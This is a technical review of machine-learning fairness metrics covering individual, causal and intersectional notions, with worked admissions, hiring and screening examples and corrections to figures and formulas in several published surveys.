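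Human judges can be biased too. Fleisher argues that averaging many judgements removes random errors but not shared ones. If most judges slightly exaggerate the difference between black and white applicants, averaging a thousand judgements will leave the same exaggeration as averaging ten. Fleisher therefore recommends using group metrics alongside any learned distance, since those metrics can reveal a bias that appears only in the totals.

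A single number may also be unable to express some comparisons. Fleisher notes that people sometimes cannot choose between two options that serve different moral values, even when one option is slightly improved. If two such values matter in admissions, there may be no correct distance between an applicant who is strong on one and an applicant who is strong on the other.

### Is similar treatment enough?

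Fleisher's main objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the distance. In a case called Universal Rejection, an admissions program recommends rejecting every applicant. It treats similar people similarly, but capable applicants can reasonably complain that it is unfair. In another case, High Risk, a program gives defendants risk scores that satisfy the Lipschitz condition, then its creators raise every score by the same large amount. The differences between scores haven't changed, so the program still satisfies the condition.

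Universal Rejection also shows how much the "individual" metrics differ. If the screening model rejected all 200 applicants, it would pass the Lipschitz condition, consistency and the flip test. The generalized entropy index would rise from 0.087 to 0.27, because it depends on whether applicants were qualified, and 70 of them were. A model that rejects everyone also satisfies statistical parity and equalized odds, so the problem isn't limited to individual fairness.

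One could reply that these programs are unjust or harmful but not unfair. Fleisher answers that nobody would correct a rejected applicant who called the decision unfair. Ben-David and colleagues hold instead that a decision about one person can be wrong, but becomes a question of fairness only in comparison with decisions about others. On either view, an auditor who relied only on a similarity metric would miss the harm.

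Fleisher also uses an example to show that defining similarity requires an idea of what is fair, a point that Poe and El Mestari later took up. In the example, one university's model favours white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. Another university's model treats a black applicant with an SAT score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400, to correct for bias in the test and unequal preparation. Each model can satisfy the Lipschitz condition with a suitable distance, so the condition alone gives no reason to call only the first one unfair.

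This argument is strong against treating individual fairness as a complete definition of fairness, but much weaker against measuring it. Fleisher accepts that the methods are useful together with others. Once an organisation has stated how it measures similarity between people, critics can dispute the measure, and auditors can check whether the model gives similar results to people who are similar by that measure.

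Even a well-chosen distance can compare people only on what is in the data. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that group and individual fairness reflect the same moral concerns. It also argues that an "individually fair" model may still be unjust to individuals, because it generalises between people with the same recorded features. For example, two borrowers may have missed the same number of payments, one through carelessness and the other during an illness. If the records don't include the reason, every metric in this family will treat them as identical.

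### What makes a notion individual?

Ben-David and colleagues try to identify what individual fairness notions have in common. They give the example of a student who is rejected by one university and later graduates with distinction from a similar one. This suggests the first university made a mistake. The student has a stronger case that the rejection was unfair if a friend from the same school got in with lower grades.

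Ben-David and colleagues call the comparison with the friend finite evidence, meaning a small set of people and decisions that proves the unfairness whatever happened to everyone else. Two people are always enough to prove a violation of the Lipschitz condition. No such set can prove a violation of statistical parity, because adding or removing people can always change whether the selection rates are equal. Ben-David and colleagues use this difference to separate individual notions of fairness from group notions.

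Ben-David and colleagues don't discuss consistency, but by this standard it is not an individual notion. Suppose the model selected an applicant and rejected all of their nearest neighbours. If five even more similar people joined the dataset and the model selected all of them, the applicant would have a perfect score. Adding close matches for everyone else in the same way would make the whole model perfectly consistent without changing any of the original decisions. The generalized entropy index does have finite evidence, since one correctly classified person and one wrongly rejected person show that it isn't zero, but it doesn't take into account whether the two are similar.

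Other work also makes the boundary between individual and group fairness less clear. *Re-formalization of Individual Fairness* (Kamishima, 2023) expresses individual fairness as statistical independence conditional on the individual, a form close to the independence conditions for groups. *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* argues that Dwork's condition is closely related to a group criterion.

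Ben-David and colleagues also require an individual notion to identify who was treated worse. Dwork's condition doesn't do this, because a violation shows only that two people were treated differently. Their proposed notion does. If a model accepts one applicant with test scores of 60 and 90 and another with 90 and 60, it should also accept an applicant with 75 and 75, whose record lies exactly between theirs. This assumes that higher scores are never a disadvantage. With two features, a violation can always be proved with at most four people, and each extra feature adds at most one more.

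Their most practical contribution is a set of scores for models that are not perfectly fair. One score is the chance that a randomly drawn person would provide evidence that a given individual was mistreated. In the screening example, where "similar" again means having the same licence status, a rejected licensed applicant has a 28% chance of drawing a selected licensed applicant, and a rejected unlicensed applicant has a 13% chance of drawing a selected unlicensed one. After ten draws, the chances of finding at least one such person are about 96% and 75%.

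These scores average 8.0% for group A and 9.4% for group B, counting everyone the model selected as zero. Unlike a gap in selection rates, this result comes with evidence that a particular applicant could use in a complaint. It still depends on how similarity is measured, and a single licence would be a very crude measure.

Different scores can also give opposite impressions of how fair the same model is. Suppose 100 applicants are all similar and the model accepts only one. One score, the share of people mistreated, is 99%, because each rejected applicant can point to the accepted one as evidence of mistreatment. Another score, the share of decisions that would have to change to make the model fair, is only 1%, because rejecting the accepted applicant would be enough. Ben-David and colleagues point out that this change would make one person worse off and nobody better off.

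## How do the surveys cover causal metrics?

Group and individual metrics detect differences in how a model treats people. Causal metrics estimate how much of a difference comes from the sensitive attribute, and by what route. They require a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second.

### What a causal graph adds

Suppose a university has two departments. Department 1 accepts 60% of applicants from either group and Department 2 accepts 20%. In group A, 80% of applicants choose Department 1, while in group B, 80% choose Department 2. The overall acceptance rates are

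Group A: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%

Group B: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%

The university fails statistical parity by 24 points, although each department treats the groups equally. In the obvious causal graph, group membership influences the choice of department, which influences acceptance. Department is then a mediator, a variable through which one variable affects another, and it accounts for the whole gap.

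A confounder instead influences both the sensitive attribute and the decision. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, give the example of a program that decides which teachers to fire. They ask whether it is unfair to teachers whose classes start the year at a low level. Overall, the program fires 5.8% of teachers with weak classes and 5.8% of those with strong ones. But the neighbourhood affects both the level of the class and the firing decision. In rich neighbourhoods, the program fires 25% of teachers with weak classes and 6.75% of those with strong ones. In poor neighbourhoods, the figures are 1% and 2%. Half the schools are in each kind of neighbourhood, so if every teacher had the same kind of class, the firing rates would be

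All weak classes: 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 1% = 13%

All strong classes: 0.5 × 6.75% + 0.5 × 2% ≈ 4.4%

Conditional statistical parity would detect this bias, because it compares teachers within each neighbourhood. Makhlouf and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that any purely statistical notion would miss it.

The same averaging would make the admissions gap disappear. If the groups are equally large, half of all applicants choose each department, and both groups get an adjusted rate of 40%. But the effect of group membership is the full 24 points, because choosing a department doesn't put someone in group A or B. The adjustment would be right only if department were a confounder. The acceptance figures alone can't show whether group membership affects department choice or the reverse, so they can't show which calculation is right.

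Makhlouf and colleagues blur this distinction in their analysis of 4,526 applicants to Berkeley in 1973, among whom women's acceptance rate was 14 percentage points lower than men's. They list department as both a mediator and a variable to adjust for. Their causal estimates show either no effect or one in favour of women, which they present as correcting a misleading gap. However, an applicant's department can't influence their sex. If nothing else in the graph influences it either, the total effect of sex equals the raw gap, according to a result reproduced in *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022). An estimate that adjusts for department is closer to a direct effect.

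### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let Ŷ(s, d) be the decision on an applicant whom the university treats as a member of group s and who applies to department d. Let D(s) be the department that the applicant would choose as a member of group s. The effects of belonging to group A instead of group B are

Total effect = P(Ŷ(A, D(A)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(B, D(B)) = 1)

Direct effect = P(Ŷ(A, D(B)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(B, D(B)) = 1)

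Indirect effect = P(Ŷ(B, D(A)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(B, D(B)) = 1)

The direct effect measures the result of changing how the university treats the applicant while keeping the department that a member of group B would choose. The indirect effect measures the result of changing only the department. The table gives the effects for the original figures and for a version in which Department 2 accepts 30% of group B but still 20% of group A.

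| | Original figures | Department 2 favours group B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rates, A and B | 52% and 28% | 52% and 36% |
| Total effect | +24 points | +16 points |
| Direct effect | 0 | −8 points |
| Indirect effect | +24 points | +18 points |

In the second version, statistical parity still shows a gap in favour of group A, although the only unequal treatment within a department favours group B. The direct and indirect effects add up to 10 points, not the total of 16, because moving to Department 1 raises an applicant's chances by 40 points at group A's rates but only 30 at group B's. An auditor therefore can't find one effect by subtracting the other from the total.

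When there are several indirect routes, a path-specific effect measures only the chosen ones. In a hiring example from Makhlouf and colleagues, sex influences both education and hobbies. They treat education as a legitimate reason for a decision and a mechanical hobby as a stand-in for sex. They therefore measure the direct route and the hobby route together, and leave education as it would be for a man. Eight of 12 applicants would then be hired, compared with nine if all were men, so the effect is −1/12. They also report an indirect effect of zero for the same applicants, but the column they use contains 10 hires, not nine, so that effect should be +1/12.

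Someone has to judge which routes are fair. In the admissions example, the university could argue that applicants choose their departments freely. A critic could reply that schools steer group B away from the subjects taught in Department 1, or that the university decides how many places each department has. The unfair effect is zero if the route through department is legitimate and 24 points if it isn't.

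### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017. It asks whether a particular person would have received the same prediction as a member of another group. For someone in group B with the record x, it requires

P(Ŷ(A) = 1 | X = x, S = B) = P(Ŷ(B) = 1 | X = x, S = B)

Here Ŷ(A) is what the prediction would have been if the person had belonged to group A and everything that group membership influences had changed accordingly. To calculate it, the auditor estimates the person's unobserved traits from their record, changes the sensitive attribute, and then recalculates everything that depends on it.

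Suppose interest in Department 1's subject is equally common in both groups, but the keenest 80% of group A apply there and only the keenest 20% of group B. An applicant from group B who chose Department 2 has a 20% chance of acceptance. Such applicants make up the less interested 80% of their group, and three quarters of them would have been keen enough to choose Department 1 as members of group A. If acceptance within a department doesn't depend on interest, their average chance would then have been

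0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

The decision is not counterfactually fair, though it would pass the test for causal discrimination, which changes the group on the form but not the department. *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape* warns against confusing these two comparisons. Carey and Wu give a correct formula for counterfactual fairness but confuse the two in their description, which changes the attribute and keeps all other attributes equal.

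Makhlouf and colleagues repeated an experiment by Kusner and colleagues on the records of 21,790 law students. A model predicted first-year grades, and they assumed a causal graph with a single hidden trait, which could represent the student's knowledge. They generated a version of each student with a different race and compared the distributions of predicted grades. The predictions favoured white students, most strongly in the comparison with black students.

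The surveys treat matching distributions of predictions as evidence of counterfactual fairness, but this test is too weak because counterfactual fairness is a requirement about individuals. If changing race raised the predictions for 20 students and lowered them for another 20, the distributions before and after the change could be identical even though 40 students' predictions had changed.

### Specialised and general surveys

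The specialised survey by Makhlouf and colleagues covers 19 causal notions. Carey and Wu's table also has 19 entries, but one of them, the ordinary difference in selection rates, is not causal. Carey and Wu published a second guide in the same year, *The Causal Fairness Field Guide*, which focuses on causal notions and their links to law and philosophy.

Carey and Wu show that many causal fairness notions are versions of one formula, "path-specific counterfactual fairness". The user chooses which causal paths to count and which facts about the people to condition on. Counting all paths gives the total effect for the whole population, or counterfactual fairness for someone with a known record.

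Equality of effort compares how much applicants would have to improve something, such as a test score, to reach a given chance of acceptance. It holds if similar applicants from both groups need the same score.

Only three of Carey and Wu's entries use the true outcome as well as the prediction. Most of the others are causal variants of statistical parity.

The two surveys differ on how hard direct and indirect effects are to measure. Both use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", whose levels are observing, intervening and imagining what would have happened. Carey and Wu put these effects on the second level, and Makhlouf and colleagues put them on the third. The third level is more accurate, because the direct effect involves an applicant who chose a department as a member of group B but whom the university treats as a member of group A. Makhlouf and colleagues explain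 that even unlimited experiments may not reveal such effects if there are hidden common causes.

General surveys give causal metrics less detail. The 27 metrics that Hort and colleagues file under causal reasoning include mutual information and other measures that need no causal graph, so the number says little about how often researchers do causal analysis. Four publications used counterfactual fairness. Another four used the "Prejudice Index" or its normalised version, both based on mutual information, and nine tested how well a program could predict the sensitive attribute from a model's internal representation of a person. The Prejudice Index is

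PI = Σ P(ŷ, s) ln [P(ŷ, s) / (P(ŷ) P(s))]

where the sum covers every combination of prediction and group. With equally large groups, the index for the admissions example is about 0.030. It would be exactly the same if the university had only one department and openly accepted 52% of group A and 28% of group B.

Matos and colleagues left out metrics that require a counterfactual prediction, so the causal totals in the two surveys aren't comparable.

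Causal methods are also unnecessary when there are no confounders and no legitimate mediators. Makhlouf and colleagues accept that the difference in selection rates is enough in that case.

### Can the data reveal the effect?

An effect is identifiable if the graph and the data allow only one value for it. Total, direct and indirect effects are always identifiable when no hidden variable influences two or more variables in the graph. Few auditors can be sure that no such hidden variable exists. An applicant's family background, for instance, might affect both their choice of department and their chance of acceptance.

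Counterfactual fairness is harder to estimate from data. The 50% chance in the admissions example depends on an assumption about interest that the application records can't confirm. If a person's choice of department as a member of one group revealed nothing about their choice as a member of the other, the figure would be 52%. If everyone in group B who chose Department 2 would have chosen Department 1 as a member of group A, it would be 60%. All three models fit the published rates exactly. Makhlouf and colleagues explain that this problem arises when the record includes a mediator, as it does here. The data can still be useful, because every model that fits these rates gives a figure between 50% and 60%, far above the actual 20%.

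Path-specific effects can be impossible to estimate from data even when there are no hidden variables. Suppose an applicant's department affects acceptance directly, which the auditor considers fair, and also affects who interviews them, which the auditor considers unfair. Both routes run from group membership to department before they split, so the auditor can't separate the fair effect from the unfair one.

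Identifiable effects still have to be estimated, and the result can depend on the method. Makhlouf and colleagues estimated the effect of sex in the German credit data in several ways. Matching similar men and women gave −0.167, which indicated discrimination against men, but the other causal estimates did not.

The main defence of causal metrics is that they make assumptions explicit. An auditor who compares acceptance rates within departments also assumes that department is a legitimate factor, but may never say so. With a causal graph, critics can dispute specific assumptions. One notion, justifiable fairness, doesn't require the whole graph, only a list of the variables through which the sensitive attribute may legitimately influence a decision. The auditor must still decide whether department belongs on the list.

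### Can race or sex be a cause?

Some researchers object to treating race or sex as a cause because nobody can change it in an experiment. Carey and Wu report the reply from Pearl and Kusner that people can reason about a change even if they can't carry it out. Critics also argue that race and sex shape so much of a person's life that it makes no sense to imagine two people who differ only in race or sex. On this view, researchers must explain what the category is before they can measure its effects.

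The objection is weaker for direct effects. Carey and Wu interpret a direct effect as the change in decisions if the admissions office were told that applicants from one group belonged to the other. An experimenter can do this by changing the group listed on the application form. The indirect effect is harder to defend because it depends on which department the applicant would have chosen had they lived as a member of the other group.

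Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest using "constitutive" diagrams instead, which show the practices and beliefs that make up a social category. For example, being steered away from certain subjects might be part of what it means to be a woman in a society, rather than an effect of being one. Carey and Wu present these diagrams as a basis for debating which practices are discriminatory, not as a metric.

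Courts sometimes make counterfactual comparisons without a formal model. *Counterfactual fairness*, a case study of an Italian ruling on a food delivery platform's ranking algorithm, describes how a judge established causes from testimony and documents and then compared the real situation with a hypothetical one. This supports the idea that counterfactual fairness fits legal reasoning. But the ruling doesn't answer the objection about race, because a protected attribute in the case was participation in a strike, which workers can choose.

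### One decision tree for both kinds of metric

*Reconciling Statistical and Causal Metrics of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Criscuolo, Martinenghi and Huang, 2025) reviews 29 papers and adds seven causal metrics to an existing decision tree with 12 statistical ones. In the causal branch, the user chooses whether to add or modify cause-and-effect relationships and whether to analyze groups or individuals. Choosing "add" and "individual" leads to counterfactual fairness, while "modify" and "group" can lead to the total effect or a path-specific effect.

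Users reach this branch only if they answer yes when asked whether they are interested in modifying the predictions. An auditor who only wants to know why the university accepts fewer people from group B would answer no and end up at the statistical metrics. Measuring a causal effect doesn't require changing any predictions, so the question excludes people who could use these metrics.

Criscuolo and colleagues acknowledge that several causal graphs can fit the same data equally well, but their tree has no question about whether the user has a credible graph. It also lacks the questions about confounders and legitimate mediators that appear in the decision diagram by Makhlouf and colleagues. Criscuolo and colleagues have not yet tested their tree in real-world use.

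The tree's definition of "no unresolved discrimination" also needs correcting. The original notion permits the sensitive attribute to influence a decision through variables that the auditor accepts as legitimate, but Criscuolo and colleagues allow no path at all from the attribute to the decision. If department is a legitimate factor, the university satisfies the original notion but fails the version in the tree.

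## How do the surveys cover intersectional groups?

Suppose a model screens 400 job applicants, 100 from each of four groups, and selects them at these rates:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Black | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Both | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The model selects 40% of men and of women, and 40% of white and of black applicants, so it satisfies statistical parity for sex and for race. An auditor who checked each attribute separately would miss that white men and black women are three times as likely to be selected as white women and black men.

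Kearns and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018. The best-known real case of intersectional bias comes from the same year, when Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) notes that the error gap for this group was larger than the gaps for gender and skin tone added together.

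### Metrics for selection rates

Kearns and colleagues proposed statistical parity subgroup fairness, which sets a limit γ for every group g in a chosen collection:

P(g) × |P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | g)| ≤ γ

P(g) is the group's share of the population, and the other factor is the gap between the group's selection rate and the overall rate. In the example, the product for each of the four intersectional groups is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, so the model meets the condition for any γ of at least 0.05. The product is 0 for men, women, white applicants and black applicants.

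The result depends on which groups are in the collection. If the collection included "white men and black women" as one group, the value would be 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. Němeček and colleagues allow only groups defined by specific values of one or more attributes, such as "white women", because they want to find a single disadvantaged group rather than a mixture of several.

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, compare the groups with each other and ignore their sizes. Their metric, differential fairness, covers every decision y and every pair of groups i and j:

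e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | i) / P(Ŷ = y | j) ≤ e^ε

The largest ratio of selection rates is 0.60 / 0.20 = 3, and the largest ratio of rejection rates is 0.80 / 0.40 = 2, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.10. Equal rates would give an ε of 0. Foulds and colleagues started from the 80 percent rule, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.22 for selection rates, and replaced its fixed cutoff with a continuous scale.

A limit on ε for the intersections also protects the broader groups. The rate for all women is an average of the rates for white and black women, so the ratio between men and women can't exceed the largest ratio among the four groups. But limiting ε for sex and race separately doesn't protect the intersections. In the example, ε is 0 for both sex and race even though the four groups have different rates.

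Foulds and colleagues also measure how much a model adds to an existing disparity, by subtracting the ε of the recorded outcomes from the ε of the predictions. If half of the white men and half of the black women were qualified, but only a quarter of the people in the other groups were, the recorded outcomes would have an ε of ln 2, or 0.69, and the model would have added 0.41. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) extends other single-attribute metrics, such as equal opportunity, to intersections.

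Worst-case metrics are simpler. *Diversity Drives Fairness* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the lowest group rate from the highest, which gives 40 percentage points in the example. It also uses average-case metrics, which average the differences between each group's rate and the overall rate. The average is 20 points with absolute differences, but it would be 0 with signed differences, because two groups are 20 points above the overall rate and two are 20 points below it.

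Their worst-case metric for equalized odds adds each group's true and false positive rates before comparing groups, so differences in the two rates can cancel out, as they do in the signed sum. It therefore shows no gap for the coin-tossing model described earlier.

### Multicalibration and maximum subgroup discrepancy

The same pattern can go unnoticed in scores. Suppose a program gives all 400 applicants a score of 0.4, and the percentages in the first table are the shares who are qualified. The score is calibrated for sex and race separately, but it is too low for white men and black women and too high for black men and white women.

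Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, requires scores to match outcomes in every group of a large collection. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the condition for each score v as

|E[c × (Y − v) | R = v]| ≤ α

where c is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. Each of the four groups gives 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. In this version, a group's share of the people with that score multiplies its error, so a small group counts for little, just as in subgroup fairness.

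Multiaccuracy is a weaker condition that takes less computation, because it averages over all scores at once. Gohar and Cheng print it as E[c × R − Y] ≤ α, but it should be |E[c × (R − Y)]| ≤ α. The printed version subtracts everyone's outcomes from one group's scores, and any model whose average score is no higher than the overall base rate would pass.

*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) compares two sets of people and looks for the group whose share differs most between them. The sets could be a training dataset and a census, or the people a model selects and the people it rejects. In the example, white men are 60 of the 160 selected applicants (37.5%) and 40 of the 240 rejected ones (16.7%), a discrepancy of 20.8 percentage points. The other three groups have the same discrepancy.

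This metric's main advantage is that the number of records it needs grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, although the number of groups grows exponentially. By the paper's formula, estimating the discrepancy to within 10 points with 90% confidence still requires about 6,150 people in the smaller set for two yes-or-no attributes, and about 18,950 for ten.

In 2025, Němeček and colleagues described their metric as conceptually different from the one by Kearns and colleagues. In a 2026 paper, they proved that the two metrics always identify the same worst group for a model's decisions. The discrepancy is the subgroup fairness value divided by the product of the overall selection and rejection rates, here 0.05 / (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.208. The newer metric therefore also gives small groups less weight, which largely explains why it needs so few records.

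| Metric | Sex alone or race alone | All four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup fairness (γ) | 0 | 0.05 |
| Differential fairness (ε) | 0 | 1.10 |
| Worst-case difference | 0 | 0.40 |
| Average-case difference | 0 | 0.20 |
| Maximum subgroup discrepancy | 0 | 0.21 |

All five metrics detect the problem, but no single cutoff works for all of them. With a cutoff of 0.1, for instance, the model would pass on the first metric and fail on the other four.

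### How weighting by size hides a small group

Foulds and colleagues give an example in which a model selects 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. The table shows what happens as the minority's share of the population shrinks.

| Minority's share | Subgroup fairness (γ) | Maximum subgroup discrepancy | Differential fairness (ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.175 | 0.71 | 2.08 |
| 10% | 0.063 | 0.32 | 2.08 |
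| 1% | 0.007 | 0.04 | 2.08 |

The model treats the minority identically in every row, but by the first metric it looks 25 times fairer in the last row than in the first. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that with a limit of 0.01, a group smaller than 1% of the population has no protection. A model that was wrong about every member of the group and right about everyone else would still pass.

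Kearns and colleagues used the weight for a statistical reason. Rates from small groups are unreliable, and the weight lets them prove that a result from a sample will roughly hold for the population. Foulds and colleagues add that a utilitarian could also defend the weight, since a gap in a large group affects more people.

The statistical reason, though, supports weighting by the number of people in a group, while the formula weights by the group's share of the dataset. In a dataset of a million records, a 1% group has 10,000 members, enough to measure its selection rate to within about one percentage point. The formula discounts that group's gap as much as it would for a group of ten in a dataset of 1,000.

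Himmelreich and colleagues also object that the weight makes a gap look smaller when the auditor has less data on the group. In their example, a model is 15% accurate for a small group and 85% accurate overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. Himmelreich and colleagues calculate that the gap rises to 0.014 if the auditor collects more records from the group until it makes up 20%. But 0.7 × 0.2 is 0.14, and the figure is about 0.11 after allowing for the drop in overall accuracy as the group grows, which makes their objection much stronger.

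They tested this on benchmark datasets by training models on growing samples of one small group at a time. In the Adult census data and a set of bank records, the weighted gap grew for every small group as its sample grew. In medical-expenditure and Titanic data, it grew for nearly all small groups, at least at first. The gap didn't grow when they enlarged everyone's samples together, so the metric discourages collecting extra data only when that data is on minorities alone.

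### The classification by Gohar and Cheng

Gohar and Cheng distinguish "independent" groups, such as women, from "intersectional" ones, such as black women, and call the two kinds together "gerrymandering groups". They sort the metrics for such groups into six families.

| Family | Requirement | Effect on small groups |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup fairness | Each group's rate is close to the overall rate, after weighting by size | Count for less |
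| Calibration-based | Scores match outcomes in every group | Count for less in the printed formula |
| Metric-based | Similar people get similar predictions, except for a small share of pairs | Groups below that share may have no protection |
| Differential fairness | The ratio between any two groups' rates stays within a limit | Count fully, but with noisy rates |
| Max-min fairness | The lowest group rate is close to the highest | Count fully, but with noisy rates |
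| Probabilistic fairness | Few people face a gap above a limit | May have no protection |

The metric-based definitions relax Dwork's Lipschitz condition, which requires similar people to be treated similarly, by allowing a small share of pairs to violate it. A variant by Kim and colleagues compares average distances within groups, so it doesn't require a distance for every pair of people.

Gohar and Cheng say that all these notions depend on how the most disadvantaged group fares, and differ only in how they identify groups and limit their number. Probabilistic fairness, which Molina and Loiseau proposed, doesn't fit that description because it limits the expected number of people who face serious discrimination. A model could therefore treat one tiny group terribly and still pass. Himmelreich and colleagues reject the metric because it requires equality for most people and drops the requirement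 for the rest.

The classification separates metrics by their mathematical form more than by the idea of fairness behind them. Subgroup fairness, differential fairness and the max-min ratio can all be calculated from one table of selection rates, as in the example with four groups. They differ in whether they subtract or divide the rates, and in whether a group's size matters. The average-case metrics that Chen and colleagues use do not fit any of the six families, and maximum subgroup discrepancy was introduced too late to be included.

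### What the general surveys leave out

Gohar and Cheng justify their survey by saying that Mehrabi and colleagues, like Caton and Haas, discuss intersections only briefly. Of the six surveys compared earlier, only the one by Matos and colleagues defines an intersectional metric, differential fairness, which they also grade for medical use.

The overlap between narrative surveys is probably part of the explanation. Subgroup fairness, multicalibration and differential fairness all date from 2018, probably too late for the list of definitions that Verma and Rubin published that year. The 2024 survey by Kheya and colleagues added none to that list.

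This gap is easy to close, because the formulas exist and need only group membership, decisions and sometimes outcomes. An auditor with a general survey could build a worst-case metric by calculating statistical parity for every intersection and comparing the highest and lowest values. Many intersections contain too few people to give reliable results, which is a harder problem.

### Small groups and sampling error

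A set of n yes-or-no attributes produces 2ⁿ intersections, and attributes with more values produce many more. Himmelreich and colleagues imagine a European audit with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. This makes

2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups

before counting age. A dataset of 10,000 people would have fewer than four in the average group.

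A selection rate from a small group is only a rough estimate of how the model treats such people in general. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate p among n people is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the measured rate is 50% in a group of 10 people, the margin of error is about 31 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. With 1,000 people, the margin is about 3 points.

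Worst-case metrics make this noise worse because they depend on the most extreme groups. If a model selects people from 40 groups of 25, and everyone has the same 50% chance, the gap between the highest and lowest group selection rates will average about 43 percentage points. With so many small groups, a large worst-case gap is weak evidence of discrimination.

Differential fairness also has a problem when a model selects nobody from a group, because one of the selection rates in the ratio is then zero. Foulds and colleagues address this with a prior, which in effect adds a small number to every count. The choice of number can affect ε more than the data do. Suppose a model selects 500 of 1,000 people in one group and none of 10 in another. Adding 1 to each count gives an ε of 1.79, and adding 0.1 gives 3.93.

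### Setting a minimum for every group

Himmelreich and colleagues set three requirements for an intersectional metric. It should not apply a lower standard to disadvantaged groups, should follow one idea of fairness consistently, and should not reward people for collecting less data or making predictions they know to be wrong. Subgroup fairness fails the first requirement, and its weighting makes it fail the third. They argue that statistical parity also fails the third, because equalising selection rates might require deliberate mistakes even when a model could predict everyone correctly.

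They propose asking whether the model works well enough for every group, instead of equally well. For a group of size n in which the model's accuracy is m, they calculate

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m) / n)

The "optimist" assumes a model is fair until the data show otherwise and takes the lowest upper limit among the groups, while the "pessimist" starts by assuming it is unfair and takes the lowest lower limit. If a model is right about 20 of 25 people in its worst group, the optimist calls it fair up to an accuracy of 93% and the pessimist up to 67%. If it is right about 2,000 of 2,500, the figures are 81% and 79%.

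The optimist's and pessimist's limits can also come from different groups. In the COMPAS data, the optimist's limit came from 1,563 African-American men aged 25 to 45, and the pessimist's from six Native American men of the same ages. The optimist's limit comes from groups that the model clearly serves worse, while the pessimist's can also come from groups about which little is known.

The optimist's metric could discourage data collection, because a shortage of data keeps the upper limit high. Himmelreich and colleagues tested for this effect in 18 datasets by training models with 10% to 100% of the records from the group that set the limit. Both metrics tended to rise as the group's sample grew. This result is encouraging but not strong, because some of these groups had only one or two members, and the team measured the models' accuracy partly on their training records, which makes it look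 higher than it is.

A minimum standard also allows large inequalities between groups. A model that is 99% accurate for white men and 71% accurate for black women passes a 70% minimum for both. Himmelreich and colleagues choose this standard deliberately and offer their metrics as illustrations. But an auditor who cares about equality would need a second metric.

### Tests that adapt to the size of the group

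In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) keep equality as the standard and test whether chance could explain a gap between a group's selection rate and everyone else's. If the group and the rest each have at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people, the test uses an ordinary confidence interval for the difference. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that all rates are equally plausible and updates it with the counts. The model fails the test for a group if the interval excludes zero.

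In the example with four groups, the model selects 20% of white women and 46.7% of everyone else, a gap of −26.7 percentage points. The ordinary confidence interval for the gap runs from about −36 to −17 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. With the same rates but only 10 people per group, the interval would run from −57 to +4 points, which includes zero, so the test would find no violation.

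The Adult census data show why small groups need a different interval. The model predicts who has a high income, and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Group | People | Ordinary interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to +48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to +4.1 | −17.6 to +17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
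| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The ordinary interval for the two girls is barely a point wide, which is far too narrow for a group of two. The formula estimates uncertainty from the group's own rate, so it treats a rate of exactly 0% as certain. Resampling the data (bootstrapping) gives the same false precision. The Bayesian interval is far wider, but it doesn't include the observed gap of about −20 points, because its starting assumption pulls extreme rates towards the middle.

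Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a fixed cutoff of 10 points by retraining models on 20 random splits of the COMPAS and Adult data. For one small COMPAS group, the fixed cutoff flagged unfairness in about half of the splits, depending on who ended up in the test data, while the new test never did. For a large group in the Adult data, the gap stayed under the cutoff, but the test showed it was real. They also found that no single limit on Kearns and colleagues' size-weighted metric could separate the gaps that passed their test from those that failed.

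They also calculate how large a group must be for an audit to be useful. If a model rejects half of the population, the test detects a disadvantage in a group of ten only if at least nine members are rejected. If the model rejects 90% of the population, the test can't detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, and in a group of exactly 35 it does so only if every member is rejected. Even without discrimination, all 35 would be rejected about 2.5% of the time. A scholarship programme that turns down nine in ten applicants could therefore reject every member of a group of 30 without failing the test.

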